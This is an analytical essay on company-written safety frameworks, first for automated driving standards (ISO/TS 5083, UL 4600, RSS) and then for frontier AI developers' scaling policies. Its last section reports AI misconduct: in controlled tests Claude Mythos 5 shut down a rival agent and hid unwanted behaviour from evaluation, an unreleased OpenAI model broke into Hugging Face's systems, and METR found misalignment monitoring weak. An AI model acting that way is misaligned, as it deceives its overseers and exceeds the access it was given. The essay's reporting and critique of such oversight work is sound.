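*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses. It is structured differently from the two earlier texts. Most of its working chapters start with objectives, continue with "requirements and recommendations", and end with "example solutions" that a company may use or ignore.

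| | White paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 157 pages | 111 pages | 158 pages |
| Requirements | None | None | Nine sections of requirements and recommendations |
| Positive risk balance | The overall goal | A goal, beside avoiding unreasonable risk | "Quantitative risk balance" is one example solution |
| Safety principles | Main text | Main text and an annex | Overview chapter and an annex |
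| Safety case | No section | No section | A section in the overview chapter |
| Machine learning | Appendix | Annex | Annex, widened to AI in general |
| After the sale | Part of the testing chapter | Part of the testing chapter | A chapter with its own requirements |

In ISO's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can ignore a "should" and still claim to comply. All nine sections fit within 20 pages, along with the objectives and much explanation. The annexes run to 113 pages and are all informative, meaning that they aren't binding. The section on validation, the step that is supposed to show that the finished car is safe in use, is less than a page long, whereas Wood and colleagues gave testing a 27-page chapter. A short requirement can still be strict if it specifies the result to be achieved.

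Hardly anyone outside the industry can check whether it does. The free preview ends before the first requirement. ISO's full text costs at least €259.90 through DIN, the German standards body, and the licence forbids buyers to disclose it to third parties. Turning the white paper, which was free to read, into a document that an assessor can apply also made it inaccessible to most passengers.

The contents list does show how ISO/TS 5083 handles the question of how safe is safe enough, which the white paper left open. One section is about defining "risk acceptance criteria", the levels of risk that a company will accept before it releases a system. The example solutions include numerical criteria and a way to validate a system by computing collision rates. The company therefore seems to choose its own criterion. If one company compared its motorway system with the average American driver, and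 another compared an equally dangerous system with the average Autobahn driver, the first system could pass and the second fail. Both companies could be following ISO/TS 5083 correctly, unless its requirements restrict the choice of criterion.

Ward calls it the first international engineering standard dedicated to the safety of automated driving systems. His firm sells audits and a one-day course on it, so he has a commercial interest in presenting it as important. The University of Warwick had earlier announced an ISO standard for low-speed automated vehicles such as shuttles. That standard sets minimum capabilities and performance requirements, including for emergency manoeuvres. This suggests that an ISO group can agree on performance requirements when the vehicle is slow and its task is narrow. Working Group 13 had to cover everything from a traffic jam feature to a driverless lorry,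 which probably made common performance limits impossible.

ISO/TS 5083 doesn't seem to require users to follow the older standards either. Ward describes it as building on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but it has no normative references, which are other documents a user must apply to comply. ISO had also received no notice, by the publication date, of any patent that a user would need. Since Mobileye holds patents on RSS, this is a further hint that nobody has to use the RSS formulas.

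### The safety case and other people's jobs

The whole white paper was organised around the twelve principles. ISO/TS 5083 still has a section on safety principles, but that section contains no requirements, and the document is organised more around the safety case. Under the definition in the November 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), a safety case must support the claim that a vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" with a given feature in a given environment.

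That is weaker than the usual claim that the system *is* acceptably safe. A company could show that it followed a careful process and still have built a car that crashes too often. The sections on risk criteria and validation should prevent most such cases if they require results as well as procedures.

The best addition in ISO/TS 5083 is its coverage of what the car relies on other people to do. A robotaxi may be safe only if someone cleans its sensors, a remote operator answers its calls, and firefighters know how to move it out of the way. The white paper was mostly about the car's own parts, though it also covered the driver's role and, in some examples, a remote operator. ISO/TS 5083 has a section of requirements and recommendations on these outside conditions and another on confirming that they hold. Its example solutions include training for users, instructions for emergency crews,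 and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Koopman and colleagues had shown how much the RSS proof depends on assumptions about the world, and a company following ISO/TS 5083 has to deal with similar assumptions in its own safety argument.

All three texts cover machine learning at the back. The annex grew from about 12 pages in ISO/TR 4804 to 17 in ISO/TS 5083, and its subject widened from deep neural networks to artificial intelligence. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements for the software that recognises pedestrians, but the general requirements still apply to the whole system. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI safety in road vehicles.

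By contrast, coverage of the period after the sale has grown. The white paper discussed field monitoring at the end of its testing chapter but did not require it. ISO/TS 5083 has a separate chapter on operation, with requirements and recommendations. The chapter keeps the earlier texts' topics of monitoring, security and software changes, and adds inspection, maintenance, repair, and the handling of crashes and incidents. This is clear progress for driverless fleets, because their software changes every few weeks or months and their operators discover many problems only once the cars are on the road.

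### The exemption clause

The scope of ISO/TS 5083 ends with an unusually broad exemption for any automated driving system "or related elements" in operation or under development before the document's publication. On a plain reading, this covers every automated car on the road on 28 April 2025 and every one that a company had started to design by then.

The clause has a reasonable purpose, since developing a car takes years and a company can't easily produce evidence afterwards for design decisions it made in 2021. ISO 26262 contains a similar exemption, but it also covers later alterations to exempt systems, which the scope of ISO/TS 5083 doesn't mention.

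Alterations matter more here than for brakes or airbags, because developers of automated driving systems rarely start from scratch. The scope gives no date after which a system must count as new, so a company that began work in 2020 and has since replaced its sensors, its planner and most of its code, a piece at a time, could argue in 2030 that it was still developing the same system. If it built a new car around an old perception system, it could also use the phrase "related elements" to claim an exemption for that part.

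ISO/TS 5083 is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without an exemption. The clause matters when someone else wants to rely on the specification. If a lawyer asks in court why a company didn't follow it, the company can answer that it didn't apply. A regulator that wanted to apply the specification to cars already on the road would have to override the clause explicitly.

It isn't clear when the exemption entered the text. The scope listed in ISO's catalogue for the July 2023 committee draft doesn't include it, but the November 2024 draft does. The working group may have added it between the two drafts, or the catalogue may have kept the wording of the original proposal.

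A planned revision could also extend the exemption to newer systems. ISO opened the revision project on 1 December 2025, seven months after publishing the specification. ISO (2025) lists the planned replacement as another technical specification with the same number. VDA, the German car industry's association, describes a technical specification as something that can develop into a full International Standard, but ISO isn't currently planning that step. The same working group is in charge of the revision. If it keeps the exemption's wording, "prior to the publication of this document" will refer to the new edition's publication date, and every system that companies began after April 2025 but before that date will be exempt from the new edition.

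### SAE's merged list

The American standards body SAE also drew on the white paper's principles in its information report J3206. The report's other sources include the US government's 2017 guidance and best practices from an industry consortium. Developers who had been reconciling several lists of principles could now work from one.

SAE acknowledges that the merged list in J3206 imposes no requirements and gives no methods, metrics or thresholds for deciding whether a car satisfies a principle. J3206 also does not use the principles to assign liability or fault, which was one of Mobileye's main aims for RSS. SAE adds that addressing every principle would support the safety of the whole system but not fully ensure it, and that a future revision might include requirements.

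### What the eleven companies went on to sell

Two of the white paper's hypothetical products soon had real counterparts. Martin described Level 3 systems for slow motorway traffic as BMW's next step in 2021. That December, Mercedes-Benz, which had been part of Daimler, won German approval for a system that drove at up to 60 km/h, the same limit as the white paper's traffic jam pilot. BMW followed with a similar system in 2024. Both companies could sell the feature only if it met UN Regulation 157, regardless of how their engineers used ISO/TR 4804.

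Robotaxis correspond to the urban pilot. Baidu has run driverless taxis in Chinese cities since 2022, and Volkswagen is preparing the ID. Buzz AD with Mobileye's driving system. Infineon and HERE sell chips and maps, so their customers make the safety claim for the complete car.

Aptiv set up its robotaxi company, Motional, with Hyundai in 2020. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2021) includes the white paper's abbreviation, SaFAD, in its list of abbreviations, next to a Singaporean technical reference for autonomous vehicles. This suggests that Motional's safety team knew the white paper and thought it worth citing publicly. It is weak evidence that the white paper influenced the cars, since the entry doesn't show which of the twelve principles changed a design. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) carries a disclaimer that the document may not fully match the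 company's current practices, so readers can't strictly hold Motional to it.

All of these products were on the road or in development before 28 April 2025, so the companies that started the text in 2018 can treat their own systems as exempt from the first version that contains requirements.

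## Did company authorship advance safety practice or displace outside standards?

The case for company authorship is that in 2017 hardly anyone outside the developers knew how these systems worked. The developers published what they knew, which let rivals and academics find mistakes in it and gave standards committees a draft to start from. The case against it is that the companies chose the human baseline, left themselves free to pick the parameter values, and held patents and committee chairs. They could also show their non-binding texts to any regulator who was considering a mandatory rule.

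Most of these premises are at least partly true, so the answer depends on what would have happened if companies had not written their own safety models. UL 4600 gives some idea, because it is a standard from the same years and the car makers did not start it.

### UL 4600 and its panel

In March 2018 a prototype self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, spoke at an event at Underwriters Laboratories. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Deborah Prince, a standards manager at Underwriters Laboratories, then began talking to him about a standard for automated vehicles. Philip Koopman, Edge Case's chief technology officer and a Carnegie Mellon University professor, became the standard's main technical author. Underwriters Laboratories published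 it as UL 4600 on 1 April 2020.

A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of comments. The panelists came from developers such as Aurora, Argo AI and Uber, as well as Intel, Nissan, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, several universities and a consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety. The industry had a large say but had to share the vote with outsiders, whereas SaFAD did not need outsiders' approval.

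UL 4600 requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. If a developer claims that its car will not hit debris, the argument might be that the sensors detect any object above a certain size in time to stop, and the evidence would be test results. Much of the 281-page standard lists things a developer might forget, such as a black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt, which a team that had tested only on pale, worn roads could miss. The items range from mandatory to recommended, and a developer can leave out those that don't matter for its vehicle.

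UL 4600 is no stricter than the company texts on the hardest question, which is how safe a car must be. It has no pass/fail criteria and, as Underwriters Laboratories (2020) acknowledged at the launch, does not cover acceptable levels of risk. The company sets the required level of safety and then argues that its car meets it.

The independent assessment is also weaker than it sounds. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor must be independent but can work for the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The company does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside, or even announce that it conforms. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that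 know about it are the people in the room."

This makes it hard to say who has adopted UL 4600. Uber's self-driving unit was its most visible supporter. In July 2019, Uber published its own safety case framework for anyone to use, and its head of safety sat on the UL 4600 panel. But Marchant (2025) reported in *Swords and Shields* that no manufacturer of automated vehicles had publicly committed to conform to UL 4600, ISO 21448 or IEEE 2846, although manufacturers' experts had helped to develop such standards. Some companies may conform privately, but UL 4600's broader panel had not brought it more public commitments than the other standards had.

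### What the companies contributed

People outside the companies had some of the necessary knowledge. Koopman had worked on self-driving cars since the 1990s, and he drew on safety lessons from aviation. The European Commission's researchers built a driver model that recognised avoidable crashes better than the two models already in the UN regulation. Only the companies had data from their own vehicles, such as how often a sensor misses a pedestrian or a test driver has to take over.

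The companies' texts contain very little of that data, and even the IEEE group relied on existing literature for its values. The companies' special knowledge would justify their authorship much better if they had published more of it.

RSS contributed a definition of a dangerous situation precise enough for others to test. Koopman's 2019 study and the Commission's simulations found faults in its rules. SaFAD is harder to test, because no experiment can refute a request for "enough time" to take over. Most corrections to RSS, however, are in other people's papers, and no company has to use them.

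Free access to these documents has depended more on the publisher than on who wrote the first draft. The original texts of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and "Safety First for Automated Driving" were both free to read. ISO/TS 5083 isn't, but anyone who registers can read UL 4600 online for free.

The claim that company drafts led to formal standards unusually quickly does badly against UL 4600.

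| Starting point | First resulting standard with requirements | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner's talk, April 2018 | UL 4600, April 2020 | Just under 2 years |
| RSS paper, August 2017 | IEEE 2846, April 2022 | 4 years 8 months |
| Start of work on SaFAD, autumn 2018 | ISO/TS 5083, April 2025 | About 6½ years |

The comparison is a little unfair to ISO, which needs agreement from national bodies around the world, while UL 4600 needed it from only one panel. The IEEE group finished only about 27 months after its first meeting, but by then it had dropped the formal model Intel had brought. ISO/TR 4804 was finished quickly because it set no requirements. Company drafts may have saved the committees some writing, but they don't seem to have sped up agreement on requirements.

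### What the companies kept for themselves

The companies took their baseline, positive risk balance, from the German government's ethics commission, but it was only one of the commission's principles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list others, including minimising the risk to vulnerable road users and making regulators responsible for ensuring safety. SaFAD made the risk balance alone its overall goal. In 2020 an ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total harm fell.

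A company that chooses its own comparison can make its cars look much safer. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as its safest. They also describe a "risk subsidy". Automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, might prevent so many deaths that a new car beats the national average even if its automated driver is worse than a person would be in the same car.

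Waymo's insurance record suggests that its fleet does not benefit from such a subsidy, since the fleet had far fewer injury claims than even the newest cars with driver assistance. But SaFAD does not call for that comparison. SaFAD's choice of baseline did not stop UN regulators from later setting a stricter one, a competent and careful driver.

The IEEE group dropped the patented model, so patents and committee posts gave the companies less control than critics might expect. The companies' texts are not binding, but neither is UL 4600.

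Marchant, a law professor who chairs an IEEE standards group, explains why voluntary safety standards spread slowly. Companies adopt a standard for plugs because their products would otherwise be incompatible with everyone else's. But a safety standard costs money to follow and adds legal responsibility, so companies have little reason to commit to one without outside pressure.

He wants courts to apply that pressure. Under his proposal, a manufacturer that conformed to the safety standards would be partly protected from liability, and an injured person could use a failure to conform as evidence of carelessness. Most American courts already admit such evidence without treating it as conclusive.

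Marchant adds that courts generally give more weight to recognised bodies such as ISO than to ad hoc groups. SaFAD's republication as ISO/TR 4804 could therefore help a company in court, even though the content changed little.

The companies have also cited their own texts when arguing against mandatory rules. In its 2020 notice, NHTSA asked how it could use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 to judge whether an automated driving system met a minimum level of safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, replied that it was too soon to decide on binding standards. Its members included Aptiv, BMW, Intel, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, all of which contributed to SaFAD.

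The alliance wanted developers to be free to choose their own process standards, and it suggested adding ISO/TR 4804 to the three options that NHTSA had named. ISO/TR 4804 contains no requirements, so a company that chose it over UL 4600 could not fail to comply. This is the clearest case of an industry group offering the SaFAD companies' text in place of a more demanding one. However, the suggestion is one sentence in a long submission, and the alliance's main argument, that there was too little data to write a rule, didn't depend on it.

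### Koopman against the car makers

Koopman is the most persistent critic of the industry's position, and he has interests of his own. He is the principal author of UL 4600 and wrote a guidebook to it, so a law requiring the standard would make his expertise more valuable. Intel also funded the 2019 study of RSS that he co-wrote, though he has often criticized the industry since.

Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that federal safety standards do not cover the software that drives the car. Recalls often come only after people have been hurt, and companies under pressure from investors have good reason to cut corners until then. He argued that other industries, such as aviation, follow their own safety standards, whereas car companies do not claim to follow theirs and some, which he did not name, reject them.

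His fairly modest remedy would require manufacturers to certify that they conform to five existing standards: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity, and SAE J3018 on road testing. The government would not have to write technical requirements itself, and the companies could hardly call the standards unworkable when their own engineers helped write them.

In Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, Koopman answers three objections that he attributes to the companies:

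- **The standards are not a perfect fit.** They let a company depart from them if it documents a good reason.
- **No single standard covers everything.** Their authors deliberately divided the subject between them.
- **They were not written for automated vehicles.** UL 4600 was, and ISO 21448 now covers such vehicles explicitly.

These answers are convincing. Against the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, he offers only one example, but it is a good one. Mercedes-Benz launched its Level 3 system in Europe before the United States, and he credits UN Regulation 157, which let the company obtain approval before the cars went on the road.

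The companies have better arguments than those three. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that American law requires a federal vehicle standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. It argued that with so few automated cars in service in 2021, nobody could show what the need was or what to measure. It also repeated NHTSA's own warnings about acting too early and pointed out that the agency could still order recalls in the meantime. *Comments on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Framework*, from the American think tank Reason Foundation, also urged the agency not to write technical standards of its own yet.

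The requirement for objective terms is the hardest for Koopman to address. Marchant notes that courts have interpreted it to require repeatable measurements. Two assessors could read the same safety case and disagree, so Congress might have to change the law before NHTSA could require one. Koopman also overstates the support for his approach when he says the Department of Transportation had already proposed it in 2020. NHTSA had only asked for comments on how it might use three of the five standards.

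The alliance's position has a large gap, though. The alliance wanted process standards such as UL 4600 to stay voluntary, and any future binding rule to test only how the whole vehicle performs. Marchant, who agrees with the government's decision to wait, explains that such tests are not enough because a developer can design a car to pass a test it knows in advance, but the real danger is a situation nobody anticipated. Under the alliance's plan, no binding rule would require a company to look for those situations, even after NHTSA had written its vehicle tests.

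Waymo's driverless record now makes it hard to argue that there is no data to learn from. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that no independently vetted data showed a safety benefit from automated driving, but the IIHS study has since made that statement out of date. He also said that the industry needed at least 100 million more miles to support any claim about deaths. Waymo has now driven well over that distance, but whether automated driving reduces deaths is still an open question.

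Others shared Koopman's impatience. The Center for Auto Safety's *Comment on ADS Framework ANPRM* (2021) called NHTSA a "bystander" and asked it to set basic safety standards. UL's *Comments on Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2021) supported a federal framework that included conformance to an agreed set of industry standards. UL also stood to gain, because it sells assessments against such standards. It is a separate company from the laboratory that publishes UL 4600.

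### Looking for a rule that gave way

The best evidence of displacement would be an official document citing RSS, SaFAD or a later version of either as the reason for dropping, delaying or weakening a rule. A lobbying letter recommending one of these texts, followed by the requested change, would be weaker but still useful evidence.

There appears to be no documented case of either kind. The most likely candidates don't fit, though the public dockets are long and could contain a comment or meeting record that does.

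NHTSA gave technical reasons for its 2020 decision to hold off on a binding standard, and it treated the company texts as possible material for a future framework, not as a reason to do without one. Having the texts available may have made the agency more comfortable waiting, but there is no sign of this in the notice.

European regulators had the same company texts as American ones, yet the European Union and the UN still adopted binding rules, so RSS and SaFAD evidently don't stop a regulator that wants to act. The American delay is probably due more to the legal requirement for objective tests and to successive governments' preference for voluntary measures.

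The closest candidate is AV STEP, a national programme for automated vehicles on public roads that NHTSA (2025) proposed in January of that year. Applicants would have needed independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases and their conformance to industry standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) took this to mean an outside assessor, which is a stricter requirement than UL 4600's. The alliance asked who would qualify, what evidence would be enough, and how the requirement could fit a system in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

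NHTSA withdrew the AV STEP proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The proposal included outside review of safety cases, which the car makers' alliance had questioned. But AV STEP was voluntary, so the withdrawal removed no obligation that companies would otherwise have faced. Also, the alliance's questions about the review concerned self-certification, and it didn't offer a company-written text as a substitute.

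The US government is again considering binding rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. That month the transport secretary asked Congress for tailored federal standards, mandatory safety management systems and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The override could displace stricter rules in some states, but through a federal programme rather than a company text. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) points out that the transport department's national strategy, published in September, creates no new binding obligations.

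On 30 July NHTSA announced that it would fund a three-year, $5 million consortium under an affiliate of SAE. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that experts and industry members in the consortium will gather data for the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Their work could reveal the data that the company texts left out, but it also gives the industry an early say in what the government measures.

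American law could even let a private text openly replace a government one. Marchant cites a 1996 act that directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A white paper by eleven companies would not qualify, but ISO/TS 5083 probably would. If NHTSA adopted ISO/TS 5083 instead of writing tests with numerical limits, companies could keep choosing their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the clause exempting systems already in development would matter far more than it does now.

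## Safety frameworks written by frontier AI companies

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, began writing their own safety frameworks when no standard covered the worst things those models might do. In a frontier safety framework, a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

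*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve safety frameworks written by frontier AI companies. All twelve include a procedure for updating the text, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

### From threshold to safeguard

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it became seriously dangerous. The company tests its models for those capabilities and ties safeguards to each threshold.

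Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to maintaining a set of protections for these models. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones, with exemptions only for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the blocks and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

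Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, which is unusual in these documents. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if two years' worth of AI progress happened in one year, probably because of automation. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (a factor of 3 from more hardware and another 3 from better algorithms), a year of doubled progress multiplies it by 81.

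| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four, covering weapons, misaligned models and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for each kind of risk | "Critical Capability Levels" and, since April 2026, "Tracked Capability Levels" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

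OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. A board committee oversees the decisions. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case before a model's wide release. All three companies have their own people decide whether a model they want to sell is safe enough.

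### What the companies tightened and loosened

When OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, it promised detailed reports on whether its safeguards work. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also no longer test for manipulation under the framework, and would handle that risk through its terms of service. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. It now said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

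By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its framework five months later, in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework's April 2026 version raised the recommended security standard and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but criticizes the governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on the company's own judgment.

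Anthropic made the largest change. Until February 2026, it had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its framework separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful company paused and the others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace.

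The current version still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither covers the case where competitors are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, which may be the usual case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

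In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its safeguards ahead of a January 2027 target. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it loosened a rule on internal openness, so unredacted risk reports must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

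GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it won't keep, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic can change the text at any time and calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments."

### Two thresholds in use

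The best evidence that a framework matters is a decision that it changed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also responding to a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The written threshold was therefore not the only cause, but it helped stop expensive work. There is no equally clear case of a company text on driving changing a decision.

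At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry's older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Car engineers had developed a similar document in a different way, though theirs covers a finished vehicle.

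Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as then defined, but admitted that ruling this out was getting difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It has since revised the definition several times. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

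In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. A threshold of 2 falls in the middle of that range, so even with a numerical limit the company has to decide whether it has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had been. That month Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

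### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the change was partly due to controlled tests in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent and hid unwanted behaviour from evaluation.

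The section on misalignment is structured like a safety case, with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The next three are that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that any hidden misalignment limited to certain situations would also do little harm. Two more claims concern monitoring and other measures that would probably prevent a catastrophe if the earlier claims were wrong. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that it is unlikely anyone has made a model misaligned on purpose.

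METR (2026) published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

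That makes the argument depend mostly on the first of the eight claims, which is also the one most likely to fail as models improve. It is a little like agreeing that a car is safe because it can't yet go faster than 10 km/h. Anthropic itself lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving outside reviewers access to unredacted material, which UL 4600 does not require.

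The review still depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in the same way, after the company shared an unredacted version. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. They may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The October review appeared more than two months after the report. New reports are due every three to six months, so a slow review can easily cover models that the company is about to replace.

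### How company text enters law

American states have mostly required companies to publish and follow their own safety frameworks instead of setting risk thresholds for them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), these developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

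Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unless a standard appears first, auditors will probably have to audit each company against its own framework.

A legal duty to follow a framework gives companies a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it complies with California's law and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also puts its legal obligations in separate documents. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the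 advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could weaken the better-known promises in its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

Outside experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies, academics and campaign groups commented on drafts. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to enforce the duties covered by the code from August 2026. Signatories must write a safety framework and share it with the EU's AI Office, but they define their own levels of acceptable risk, much as companies using ISO/TS 5083 do.

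Under the AI Act, the code is a stopgap until European standards exist. No standards body appears to have published a standard with thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems in general.

The closest thing to a shared American text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of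 the deal as "police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

OpenAI has since proposed a common measure, perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It would at least be repeatable, as American law requires of a vehicle standard. But NHTSA's warning about choosing the wrong measure also applies to perplexity, because a small model trained on biology papers could have a mediocre overall score and still be dangerous.

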